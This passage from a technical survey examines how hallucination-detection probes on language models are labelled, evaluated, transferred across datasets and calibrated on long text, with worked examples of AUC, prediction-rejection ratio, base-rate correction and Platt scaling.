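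Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) had already combined the two approaches in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* They started with ChatGPT's biographies and the human fact labels from Min, Krishna and colleagues, and had GPT-4o map those labels back onto the original words. For example, "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" contains a true fact about the date and a false one about the place, so "March 9, 1941" is labeled true and "Ramos Mejia" false. They then checked and corrected the output by hand. The resulting dataset, HalluEntity, has 157 biographies with 18,785 entities, 15% of them false.

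"Entity" here covers every unit of the text, including words like "he" and "on", which always count as true. The original annotators judged about 32% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies to be unsupported. A biography has about 35 facts, of which about 11 are false, and about 120 entities, of which about 18 are false. Switching from facts to entities therefore halves the base rate of false items, although their number rises.

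The broad definition also affects which detectors score well. With Llama-3 8B as the reader, a score based on the probability of each token had an AUC of 0.57. A method called Focus reached 0.78, but it gives a score of zero to every word outside a list of keywords. Some of its advantage probably comes from ignoring words like "he" and "on", which takes no knowledge of the facts. Obeso and colleagues score only names, dates and similar spans, so their probes don't gain this advantage. The AUCs on the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

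In most annotation methods of 2026, a language model marks spans and a program matches them to tokens. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, made two changes that would be useful in other methods. First, when the model paraphrases a passage instead of quoting it, another prompt restores the exact wording, which succeeds for 98.1% of fragments, so fewer annotations are lost. Second, four critic models each read a text several times, and a token's label is a weighted average of their votes, which preserves disagreement that a yes-or-no label would hide. The weights are chosen to match the labels of two stronger models on a small sample. If the weights were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, a token marked only by the last critic, but in every reading, would have a label of 0.5.

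Disagreement is common. The texts are solutions to mathematical problems, and on one set of them GPT-4.1 matched the reference labels with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 47%. The best critic, o4-mini, reached 71%. Mathematics also allows a check that biographies do not. The team discards any solution that ends in the wrong answer if no critic has marked an error in it.

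Labelling is easier still when the correct information is in a supplied document, because nobody has to search for it. RAGTruth, a dataset of this type, consists of model responses in which human or machine annotators mark anything that the document does not support. Even here, the rules for turning marked spans into labels vary. In *LEMON* (2026) and *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), a token counts as false if any of its characters fall inside a marked span. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), a word counts as false only if more than half of it falls inside one. This affects only the edges of spans. Datasets differ far more in how long the spans are and how much of the text they cover. In RAGTruth, spans average 9.4 tokens and make up about 5% of the text. In the data from *External Observers May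 See More Clearly*, false spans in answers by the small model SmolLM2 average 12 tokens and make up 29% of the text. For TinyLlama, on questions from the same collection, they average 27 tokens and make up 59%. A span of 27 tokens is about a sentence long, so it is hard to tell from the label which word is wrong.

### How often the annotator is wrong

Obeso and colleagues tested their labels in several ways. In the simplest test, a person checked 50 annotated spans without seeing the labels and agreed with 84% of them. With only 50 spans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. The 84% is lower than the 88% to 96% agreement between the freelancers who checked biographies, but the tasks differ because the freelancers consulted only Wikipedia. The test also cannot detect anything the annotator missed, because the person saw only the spans it had marked.

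The next test used texts in which the locations of the errors were already known. A language model rewrote Wikipedia passages as conversational text, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged, and then inserted subtle errors such as a wrong date or a misattributed quotation. The annotator found 729 (80.6%) of the 904 errors inserted in 100 of these texts. In the unchanged parts, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the spans it marked.

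The annotator marked 729 spans that contained an inserted error and labelled all of them as false. It missed the other 175 errors because it never marked the spans that contained them. Its mistakes on marked spans were therefore all true entities labelled as false.

Natural errors could well be harder for the annotator to catch than inserted ones. Obeso and colleagues say that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than what a model writes freely, and an inserted error replaces something that the annotator can look up. On the other hand, the rewriting may have introduced a few real errors into the supposedly unchanged text, which would make the 15.8% false-positive rate too high, but the team says it saw no sign of this.

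### What the mistakes do to a probe

Suppose the annotator marks 100 spans, of which 20 are really false. It labels all 20 as false, and also 15.8% of the 80 true ones, which is about 13. The labels then show about 33 false spans instead of 20. In general, if the real share of false spans is r, the labelled share is

r + 0.158 · (1 − r).

A probe that is perfectly calibrated to these labels will overstate the risk. If the annotator's rate of wrong flags is the same at every score, inverting the formula gives the real share of false spans at each score.

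| Score from a probe calibrated to the labels | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spans that are really false | 5% | 20% | 41% | 64% | 88% |

The error is largest for low scores, where most true entities should be. Only 1 in 20 spans with a score of 0.20 would be false, although that score looks like a reason for concern. In practice, the wrong flags are probably not spread evenly but more common for obscure facts, which a probe is also likely to score high. In that case, low scores would be closer to the truth than the table shows, and high scores would be further from it.

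The errors that the annotator misses do not make up for this. If a text has 100 entities and 20 are false, the annotator would miss about 4 of the false ones and mark the other 16. If it also marked all 80 true entities, about 29 of the 96 marked spans would still be labeled false. The missed errors also affect evaluation, because the AUC counts only marked spans and so leaves them out. They are probably the subtle errors, so the probes may face an easier test than a reader would.

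Obeso and colleagues point out that label errors limit a probe's measured performance, and the limit can be estimated. About 61% of the 33 spans labelled false really are false. Suppose a perfect probe ranks every false span above every true one, and the true spans wrongly labelled false are a random sample of all true spans. Measured against the labels, the probe's AUC would be 0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.5, or about 0.81. Yet the team's LoRA probe for Llama-3.1-8B has an AUC of 0.894 on LongFact. Under the same assumptions, even a perfect probe could reach that figure only if at least about 79% of the spans labelled false really were false.

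So at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The texts may contain that many false entities, since the prompts were designed to elicit them. The annotator may wrongly flag fewer true entities in natural text than in the test, although Obeso and colleagues expect natural text to be harder. Or the probe may also give high scores to the true entities that the annotator wrongly flags. This is plausible because an obscure fact is hard for the annotator to verify and unlikely to be familiar to the probed model. The AUC would then partly measure agreement between the probe and the annotator on which claims seem doubtful, as well as the probe's ability to detect false ones.

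The team relabelled 224 texts with Claude Opus 4, which is more capable than the original annotator, Sonnet 4, and scored the same probes against both sets of labels. With Opus 4's labels, the AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.933 to 0.941 for Llama-3.3-70B. If the probes had only learned Sonnet 4's quirks, their AUCs should have fallen. But the comparison cannot reveal mistakes that the two annotators share. Both come from the same company, and a fact that is hard to find on the web is hard for both to find.

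### Using one model's text to train another model's probe

Labels of this kind describe a text, not the model that wrote it, so they can be reused to train a probe on a different model. A developer runs the labelled text through the new model and trains the probe on the resulting hidden states. Obeso and colleagues trained their Mistral-Small-24B probe this way on text from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUC stayed within 0.02 of the usual value. Their main probes also reuse text across models, with a training set that pools responses from five models, including 2,000 long texts each from Gemma, Qwen and Mistral.

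The saving is large, since the new model only has to process the texts once and nobody has to pay for another round of searches. It is less clear how well the method works when one model is much stronger than the other, because the Mistral test used two models of fairly similar ability. The team also found that every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. They suggest that larger models' text includes correct facts that a smaller model hasn't learned and therefore can't identify as true. A much stronger model also makes fewer of the crude mistakes common in an 8B model's biographies, so a probe trained on those might miss the mistakes that remain.

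Reusing a public dataset also spreads its annotator's mistakes. If the dataset marks a true but obscure citation as false, every probe trained on it gets the same wrong label, whichever model the probe is used on. When two such probes agree about a claim, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their labels had been produced separately.

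## Why do some evaluations find that transfer fails almost completely?

In the tests by Obeso and colleagues, probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts. That is a serious loss, but the short-answer probes still did far better than chance. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes for *Hidden Failures in Robustness* and found that on long answers the probes did little better than chance once the test data differed from the training data. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams define a long text and an error.

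### Five degrees of distribution shift

Stacey and colleagues call their evaluation ProbeDrift. Three of its six test sets have short answers, averaging 2.1 words: TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and CoQA (questions about a passage, asked in conversation). The other three have longer answers: PubMedQA (biomedical research questions) and two sets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Each probe trains on 1,800 examples, so a fall in its score cannot come from having less data. The examples come from one of five sources, roughly in order of distance from the test set:

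1. the same dataset as the test (the in-distribution setting)
2. nine other datasets, with 200 examples from each, covering both question answering and summarisation (leave-one-out)
3. one other dataset for the same task
4. several datasets for the other task, such as three sets of summaries when the test consists of questions
5. one dataset for the other task.

The probe that held up best is a version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. It takes the average of the language model's middle-layer hidden states over all the answer's tokens and gives the whole answer one score.

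### The prediction-rejection ratio

AUC needs every answer to be either right or wrong. Stacey and colleagues grade answers on a scale from 0 to 1 using AlignScore, a small language model trained to judge whether one text supports another, which they use to compare each answer with a reference answer. They therefore need a measure that works with partial grades. They discard the answers one at a time, starting with those the probe is least sure about, and record the average grade of the remaining answers at each step. The area under this curve, A, goes into the prediction-rejection ratio:

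PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random).

A_random is the area when answers are discarded in random order, and A_oracle is the area when the worst answers are discarded first. Suppose four answers have grades of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.0. Their average is 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 in expectation under random discarding. Discarding the worst answers first gives averages of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.825. A probe that discards the 0.6 answer first, then the 0.0 and then the 0.8, gives averages of 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.775. Its PRR is (0.775 − 0.6)/(0.825 − 0.6), or 0.78.

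A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. When the grades are either right or wrong, PRR is usually close to 2 × AUC − 1, so a PRR of 0.32 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.66.

### The results for Llama-3.1-8B

| Probe and training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe, same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Middle-layer probe, nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
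| Middle-layer probe, one dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Middle-layer probe, several datasets, other task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Middle-layer probe, one dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Sequence probability (no training) | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Released probe from Obeso and colleagues | 0.38 | −0.02 |

Each figure averages three test sets. The long-answer scores in the four shifted settings are too close to rank, because most results come from a single training run. When Stacey and colleagues repeated some of the training five times on a smaller version of the test, the scores under shift had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05. Gemma-2-9B had similar results, scoring 0.32 on long answers in distribution and 0.01 when the training data came from nine other datasets.

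The sixth row shows the simplest baseline, which multiplies the probabilities that the language model gave to the tokens it wrote. It needs no training, so its score is the same in every setting. On short answers, it beats the middle-layer probe in all four shifted settings. For checking short answers on unfamiliar data, this baseline would work better than any of the tested probes alone.

On long answers, the baseline and the other untrained methods fail too. Stacey and colleagues tried nine untrained methods, including semantic entropy, and the best scored 0.10. Poor transfer therefore can't explain all the near-zero scores, because methods that involve no transfer do no better. Either errors in these answers are very hard to detect, or the grades don't reliably identify which answers contain errors.

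### What counts as long, and as wrong

The long answers in ProbeDrift average 37.5 words, ranging from 21 for XSum to 54 for CNN/DailyMail. Han and colleagues studied texts of up to 512 tokens that contained dozens of claims. ProbeDrift gives each answer a single score, even when a summary contains one wrong name and four correct facts. Averaging the hidden states over about fifty tokens also dilutes the wrong name's contribution.

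*PARALLAX* (2026) found a similar failure when token probabilities were used to separate whole hallucinated responses from sound ones, with an AUC of only 0.51 on RAGTruth. Obeso and colleagues instead scored single entities in text by Llama-3.1-8B, using a measure of how improbable the tokens were under the model, and reached 0.76 on LongFact. Most tokens in a response reflect choices of wording, so their probabilities carry little information about whether the facts are right. The two datasets differ in other ways, but scoring entities instead of whole responses probably accounts for part of the gap.

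The kind of error also differs. A summary is usually wrong because it contradicts the article it summarises, and the probes of Obeso and colleagues do not target such errors. AlignScore could also give a low grade to a summary that accurately reports a different part of the article from the reference summary. One of the ProbeDrift researchers compared 50 pairs of XSum summaries and chose the better one in each. AlignScore's agreement with those choices was 0.32, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means full agreement. On SciQ and TriviaQA, its agreement was 0.84.

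Even on short answers, AlignScore can be misleading when its scores are converted into yes-or-no verdicts. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) marked answers as correct if they scored at least 0.5. These verdicts matched a person's on 60% of SciQ answers, while a language model judge's matched on 94%.

Stacey and colleagues also graded the answers with GPT-5. By these grades, a probe trained on nine other datasets scores 0.14 on long answers, up from 0.03. It averages 0.16 on XSum, 0.32 on PubMedQA and −0.07 on CNN/DailyMail. The overall score is still poor, but the probe was trained on AlignScore's grades, and the results on PubMedQA change much more when GPT-5 also grades the training answers.

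| Grades used in training | Grades used in testing | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

In the last row, a probe trained only on summaries reaches 0.46 on biomedical questions, a third below its in-distribution score but still well above chance. In the third row, a probe trained on GPT-5's grades does slightly worse than chance at predicting AlignScore's grades for the same kind of answer, so the two graders must be measuring different things. Part of the reason may be that some PubMedQA answers are a bare "yes" or "no", which AlignScore grades low, whereas GPT-5 would presumably accept a correct "yes". These results cover only one dataset and one language model, but they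 undermine the claim that almost nothing transfers to long answers.

Summaries do seem to be hard for probes, however they are graded. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes trained on RAGTruth's document-based labels had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on questions from another dataset, HaluEval, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. RAGTruth also contains summaries, so having the same task in the training data was not enough for strong transfer, though these AUCs are well above 0.5.

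### Why the released long-form probe also failed

The last row of the results table is surprising because Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on long texts. Stacey and colleagues took the published LoRA probe for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 10,000 texts with entity labels, and treated each answer as a single entity. The probe scored 0.01 on XSum, −0.01 on CNN/DailyMail and −0.05 on PubMedQA.

Taking the highest score across a whole answer is a poor fit for the probe, because the final stage of its training ignores the text between entities. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Obeso and colleagues scored entire solutions to math problems the same way and still got an AUC of 0.88. The mismatch between factual errors and departures from a reference summary probably matters more.

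The released probe also reached only 0.37 on TriviaQA, although its training data included TriviaQA and its published AUC there was 0.965. Obeso and colleagues had removed the questions that the model answers inconsistently, which makes the test easier. Their probes also read hidden states from the instruction-tuned model, while the main experiments in ProbeDrift use the base model. The low score on long answers may thus result from several mismatches, and we can't infer from it how the probe performs on names in a biography.

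### Conflicting claims in earlier work

ProbeDrift surveyed 16 earlier papers on probes. Three did not test on unfamiliar datasets, and no two of the other 13 used the same combination of them. Of those 13, eight lacked a strong probe for comparison, meaning one trained on a middle layer, and six lacked a baseline built from token probabilities.

Seven papers reported that their method beat every baseline on unfamiliar data, but none compared it with both uncertainty measures and a middle-layer probe. Obeso and colleagues, for example, used several uncertainty measures but no middle-layer probe. Claims of robustness therefore often mean that a method beat weak baselines under one mild change of data. Such claims can be true but provide little evidence of how the method would perform under a larger change.

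### The signal is still there, in another direction

To see why the scores fall, Stacey and colleagues compressed the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to the two dimensions that best predict AlignScore on the training data. They then measured how well predictions from these two dimensions ranked the test answers. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

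| Test set | Training data | On the training data | On the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | same dataset | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| TriviaQA | nine other datasets | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| PubMedQA | same dataset | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| PubMedQA | nine other datasets | 0.62 | −0.07 |

Directions fitted on the nine other datasets predict the training grades well but have no useful relation to the grades on PubMedQA. Because a new fit on PubMedQA does find a relation, Stacey and colleagues conclude that the hidden states still carry information about correctness, but in directions that the original probe does not use. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with the first high for wrong quiz answers and the second high for wrong medical answers. A probe trained on the quiz answers would put its weight on the first number and miss the medical errors, although a probe trained on medical answers could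 find them.

Another possibility is that a probe trained on PubMedQA learns something particular to that dataset, such as the low grades of bare yes-or-no answers. Such a cue would count as information about correctness in this analysis, though it would have little to do with truth. The team found that separating the two kinds of answer is not enough for good predictions, so the format can't explain everything, but it could explain some of the 0.35.

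A shared direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B often failed to transfer between kinds of falsehood, and one had an AUC of about 0.28, but a probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on each. This shows that those datasets share a direction. Because the probe was trained on the same kinds it was tested on, though, it's unclear whether anyone could find that direction without labels from the target data.

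### Which design choices help

The table averages results from six language models on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA.

| What the probe reads | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average of the answer's tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last layer, average of the answer's tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token only | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

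A developer who looked only at the first column would see almost no difference between the three designs, but the first is clearly better after a change of task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect. Probes trained on simple statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning that they ranked true and false statements in reverse. Probes from the middle layers handled the negated statements well.

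The type of classifier mattered less. Stacey and colleagues got similar results from networks of different depths. A linear probe fitted by gradual optimisation was nearly as robust as the network, scoring 0.24 against the network's 0.29 with nine other datasets, and 0.26 against 0.25 after a change of task. Linear probes fitted in one step by a formula did worse, scoring 0.12 and 0.05. Four times as much training data raised the scores of the middle-layer probe on Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.02 to 0.04.

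These lessons come mainly from the short answers. On PubMedQA, with AlignScore as the measure and the nine other datasets as training data, the average score for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B was −0.05 or lower at every layer tested. Averaging is also hard to carry over to single claims, because it suits a score for a whole answer, while a reader who wants to know which date is wrong needs the scores for that date's tokens. The choice of layer is easier to carry over and is worth testing on entity probes, since Obeso and colleagues read a layer close to the end of the model by default.

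The choice of training grades also matters for short answers. When AlignScore graded the test, probes trained on GPT-5's grades were slightly more robust than probes trained on AlignScore's grades (0.56 against 0.52 with nine other datasets), even though that test favoured the AlignScore-trained probes.

### Falling back on token probabilities

Because sequence probability does well on short answers and needs no training, the team combined it with the middle-layer probe in a method called hybrid back-off. It first measures how far an answer's hidden state lies from the training data, using a distance that takes account of how widely the training data spread in each direction. The answer's position among the training distances, on a scale from 0 to 1, is R. The weight on sequence probability is then

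W = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and W = 1 otherwise,

and the probe gets the remaining weight, 1 − W. An answer with R = 0.2 gives 70% of the weight to sequence probability and 30% to the probe. An answer further out than half of the training data ignores the probe completely.

On short answers, hybrid back-off scores 0.66 in distribution and 0.61 when trained on nine other datasets, better than the probe or sequence probability alone. In the three settings with larger shifts it scores 0.57, the same as sequence probability, which suggests that it has stopped using the probe for almost every answer. On long answers it scores 0.20 in distribution, worse than the probe's 0.32, and about 0 elsewhere, because it falls back on a baseline that is no better than chance. It also replaces each score with its rank among all the test answers, so it can't score a claim as the model writes it.

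In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha (2025) added dataset-independent features to a hidden-state probe. This usually improved transfer but sometimes made it worse.

### What this means for claims in open-ended text

None of the ProbeDrift results measures a probe on single claims in freely written text, but they show that a high score on familiar data is weak evidence of performance on other data. Obeso and colleagues did test probes on freely written text, including after a change of subject to medicine. However, their test questions still asked for long factual answers and the same annotator supplied the labels, so their good results are little evidence of how well probes transfer to a different task.

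Srey and colleagues ran the closest test of the missing case. They trained linear probes on about 7,000 short answers from seven benchmarks, then applied them to claims extracted from long texts about 500 subjects, including people, books and cities. Three language models with 8 to 12 billion weights wrote the texts. The training data included no long texts and no labels for these subjects, yet the probes' scores carried some information about which claims were false.

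The probes' results were modest and varied by model and subject. For Qwen-3-8B, probes that read compact summaries of the model's internal values were among the best methods on average. For Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, methods without training often did as well or better. Some probes were close to chance on some subjects. Training on claims did not solve the problem either. A hidden-state probe trained on 256 claims from biographies had an AUC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set, but averaged 0.62 on the eight other groups of texts. The entropy of the model's token probabilities, which requires no training, averaged 0.68 on those groups.

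These figures are uncertain. For those eight groups, GPT-5.4-mini labelled the claims without looking up evidence, so the labels depend on what it learned in training. False claims were also rare in some groups. About 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books counted as false, so changing a few labels could easily shift the AUC by several points.

A probe trained on short answers thus probably ranks claims in open-ended text better than chance on average. The 0.10 gap would put its AUC near 0.75 on LongFact, where conditions are favourable, but Srey and colleagues found that it can drop close to 0.5 on particular subjects. Anyone using such a probe on a new subject would have to label some claims from that subject to find out which case applies.

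## Do the scores hold up as probabilities on long text?

A probe can rank claims well even if its scores are poor estimates of probability, so a good AUC doesn't show that the scores are calibrated. Researchers have measured calibration for probes on short answers and for other confidence scores on long texts. But no published study appears to have measured it for a probe trained on short answers and applied to claims in long texts.

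### What the "well-calibrated" curve measures

Han and colleagues call their claim probes well calibrated. As evidence, they sort the claims by the probe's estimate of how likely each claim is to be true, discard the lowest-scoring ones, and plot the share of true claims among the rest against the share discarded. For most of their models, the curve rises as they discard more. However, the plot does not show the scores. The example below uses two invented probes that score the same six claims.

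| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In fact | true | true | true | false | true | false |
| Probe P's estimate that it is true | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Probe Q's estimate that it is true | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Four of the six claims (67%) are true. Discarding the one, two or three lowest-scoring claims raises the share to 80%, 75% or 100%. These figures are the same for both probes because they rank the claims the same way. But P's estimates average 0.67, which matches the share of true claims, while Q's average 0.97. A product that displayed only claims scored 0.9 or higher would show two claims with P, both true, and all six with Q, including the two false ones.

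Apart from ranking, the curve depends only on the share of claims that are true before any are discarded. That share was 71.4% for Llama-3.1 70B, 56.1% for Gemma-2 9B, 54.1% for Llama-3.1 8B and only 33.5% for Llama-3.2 3B. Han and colleagues report that the 3B model's probe improves on random guessing only after more than 70% of the claims are discarded, and they interpret this as weaker calibration. "Random guessing" probably means 50% accuracy. If it meant discarding claims at random, the probe's AUC could be no higher than about 0.55, but they report 0.73. With that AUC and only a third of the claims true, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have to discard more than half of the claims before most of the remaining ones were true (assuming the scores of true and false claims are bell-shaped with equal spread). The 3B model's probe therefore passes 50% so late mostly because most claims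 in the model's biographies are false.

Obeso and colleagues don't claim that their probes' scores hold up as probabilities on long text, and their main results are AUC and recall at 10% false positives. The scores may be reasonably calibrated on text like their training text, because the last stage of training uses log loss on each span's highest score, and a probe minimises log loss by giving probabilities that match the labels. However, the labels wrongly mark some true entities as false. A probe trained only on short answers hasn't been fitted to long texts in this way. In their illustrations, the team hide token scores below 0.4 in a legal text, 0.25 in a medical one and 0.30 in a mathematics solution. They don't explain why the cut-offs differ, and may have chosen them only to make the pictures readable.

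The closest thing to a calibration check on long text comes from Goodfire's two-probe system for Gemma, which flagged entities that scored above 0.7. Between 85% and 88% of its flags were correct. A calibrated probe would give a similar result, but this figure combines all scores between 0.7 and 1, and Goodfire trained that probe on long texts rather than short answers.

### Where researchers have measured calibration error

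*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) measured expected calibration error for single claims in long texts, using seven language models and three sets of prompts. The scores came from the models' own judgements and from sampling, not from hidden-state probes. The table gives results for Llama-3 8B with three scoring methods. In the first, the model reads one claim and the score is the probability it gives to the word "True". In the second, the model rates its confidence from 0 to 10. In the third, the score is the share of extra sampled responses that support the claim.

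| Method | AUC, biographies | Calibration error, biographies | AUC, LongFact | Calibration error, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.745 | 0.326 | 0.698 | 0.143 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.711 | 0.268 | 0.669 | 0.035 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.831 | 0.100 | 0.773 | 0.085 |

On LongFact, the rating from 0 to 10 has the lowest AUC of the three methods but also the lowest calibration error, so a developer who chose a method by its AUC would reject the best-calibrated one. Each method ranks claims better in biographies than on LongFact, but is worse calibrated in biographies.

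Calibration was also worse for single claims than for whole responses. For the sampling method on biographies, the error was 0.100 per claim but 0.056 when the team compared each response's average score with its share of true claims. Averaging lets an overrated claim offset an underrated one, so a low response-level error is weak evidence that the scores for individual claims are well calibrated.

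*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses tasks with a single correct long output, such as multiplying two matrices, so a program can mark each element right or wrong by exact comparison, without a fact-checker. The team tested more than 50 language models, mainly with scores derived from token probabilities. Some of these scores, such as entropy, aren't on a scale from 0 to 1, so the team had to convert them before measuring calibration. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which also doesn't use a probe, trains a language model to state its confidence in each claim. During training, the model sees an output and a copy with the poorly matched confidences corrected, and learns to prefer the copy.

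Calibration studies of hidden-state probes have so far not used long texts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with an 8B model's stated confidence on questions about future events. Their AUCs were nearly identical (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's calibration error was lower, at 0.044 compared with 0.093. On questions from two other news sources, the probe's error rose to 0.064 and 0.140.

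Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to other datasets. The probe reads the hidden state just before the answer, after the model has finished its reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

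| Test set | Answers that are correct | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (as in training) | 73% | 0.948 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.913 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.826 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.705 | 0.075 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94% | 0.864 | 0.398 |

The first four sets contain short factual questions, on which the model's stated confidence was far worse, with errors from 0.18 to 0.66. The SimpleQA figure looks better than it is, because if the probe was overconfident throughout, its average score was about 0.14, twice the actual share of correct answers. In mathematics, the probe still ranks answers well, but its scores can't be used as probabilities. Xi and colleagues therefore claim calibration only for factual question answering.

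In the same study, the best layers for calibration and ranking were about 60% to 65% of the way through the model, and performance outside TriviaQA declined in layers closer to the output. This is another reason to test a middle layer for entity probes.

### Correcting for a different base rate

A short-form training set often contains equal numbers of true and false answers because the researchers balanced it. In the long text, perhaps 20% of the claims are false. The correction follows from Bayes' rule. For a given hidden state *h*,

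odds that the claim is false = [P(h | false) / P(h | true)] · [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the base rate, the share of claims that are false. The first factor measures how much more typical *h* is of false claims than of true ones. If it is the same in both settings, only the second factor changes, so

new odds = old odds · [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

Lowering the base rate from 50% to 20% multiplies the odds by 0.25. The odds for a score of 0.7 then fall from 2.33 to 0.583, which is a probability of 0.37.

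| Score on the balanced set | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability where 20% are false | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

To see only claims that are more likely false than true, a reader would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. For a linear probe, this is equivalent to adding log 0.25, or −1.39, to the constant *b* and keeping the threshold at 0.5. The developer also needs to know the new base rate. If 20% of claims are false, checking 200 randomly chosen claims would estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points.

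The correction assumes that true claims have the same distribution of hidden states in both settings, that false claims do too, and that only the proportions of the two may differ. This holds exactly if a researcher balanced a dataset by dropping true items at random. It is less likely to hold in long text, for two reasons. The hidden state at a date in the third paragraph is computed from hundreds of earlier tokens, which a quiz answer doesn't have. Also, the filter that Obeso and colleagues applied to TriviaQA removes uncertain cases, which are common in biographies. Suppose a model would get a date wrong on two out of five attempts, and the probe scores it 0.5 because it looks equally like the known and the unknown facts in the training set. The correction would lower the score to 0.2, although the right figure is 0.4.

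Xi and colleagues' results show that the correction can make a probe's estimates worse. The share of correct answers fell from 73% on TriviaQA to 27% on EntityQuestions, yet the uncorrected probe stayed calibrated. The correction would have lowered a 0.50 estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, which was about right, to 0.12. The probe probably stayed calibrated because EntityQuestions covers more obscure things, and the probe can already detect that the model lacks information about them. Its scores fell along with the accuracy, so the correction would count the same evidence twice.

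The base rate cannot explain the MATH-500 result either, although Xi and colleagues attribute it to the difference in accuracy. If only the base rate had changed, correct answers would have scored as they did on TriviaQA, and there would have been more of them. The average score would then have been at least 0.73, and the calibration error at most 0.94 − 0.73 = 0.21. The actual error was 0.398, so the hidden states must also have changed.

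Whether to apply the correction therefore depends on why the base rates differ. If a researcher balanced the training set, the correction undoes that choice. If the new text covers harder subjects, the probe's scores may have already shifted in response. Moving from balanced quiz answers to biographies usually involves both, and separating the two effects requires labels from the long text.

### Refitting the scale on labelled long text

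With some labelled claims from the long text, a developer can fit a new scale and keep the probe itself. Platt scaling does this with two numbers. It converts the score *p* into log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), and computes

q = σ(a · z + c).

An optimiser chooses *a* and *c* to minimise the log loss on the labelled claims. The base-rate correction is the special case in which *a* is 1 and *c* is the logarithm of the odds ratio. The extra parameter *a* matters because probes lose accuracy on long text. When a probe's AUC falls, the same score is weaker evidence, so the right probabilities lie closer to the base rate, which requires an *a* below 1. With *a* = 0.6 and *c* = −1, for example, scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.09, 0.27 and 0.58. If the AUC fell to 0.5, *a* would be 0 and every claim would get the base rate. The scores would be calibrated but couldn't separate hallucinated claims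 from correct ones, so a low calibration error is useful only if the AUC is also good.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled claims by score, counting true claims as 0 and false ones as 1, and averages neighbouring values wherever a higher one comes before a lower one. For example, six claims with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method is unreliable with so few labels, because it assigns certainty to the top and bottom scores on the basis of two claims each. Platt scaling can usually manage with a few hundred labels, while isotonic regression tends to need a thousand or more. Neither method improves the ranking. Platt scaling with a positive *a* leaves the AUC unchanged, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties.

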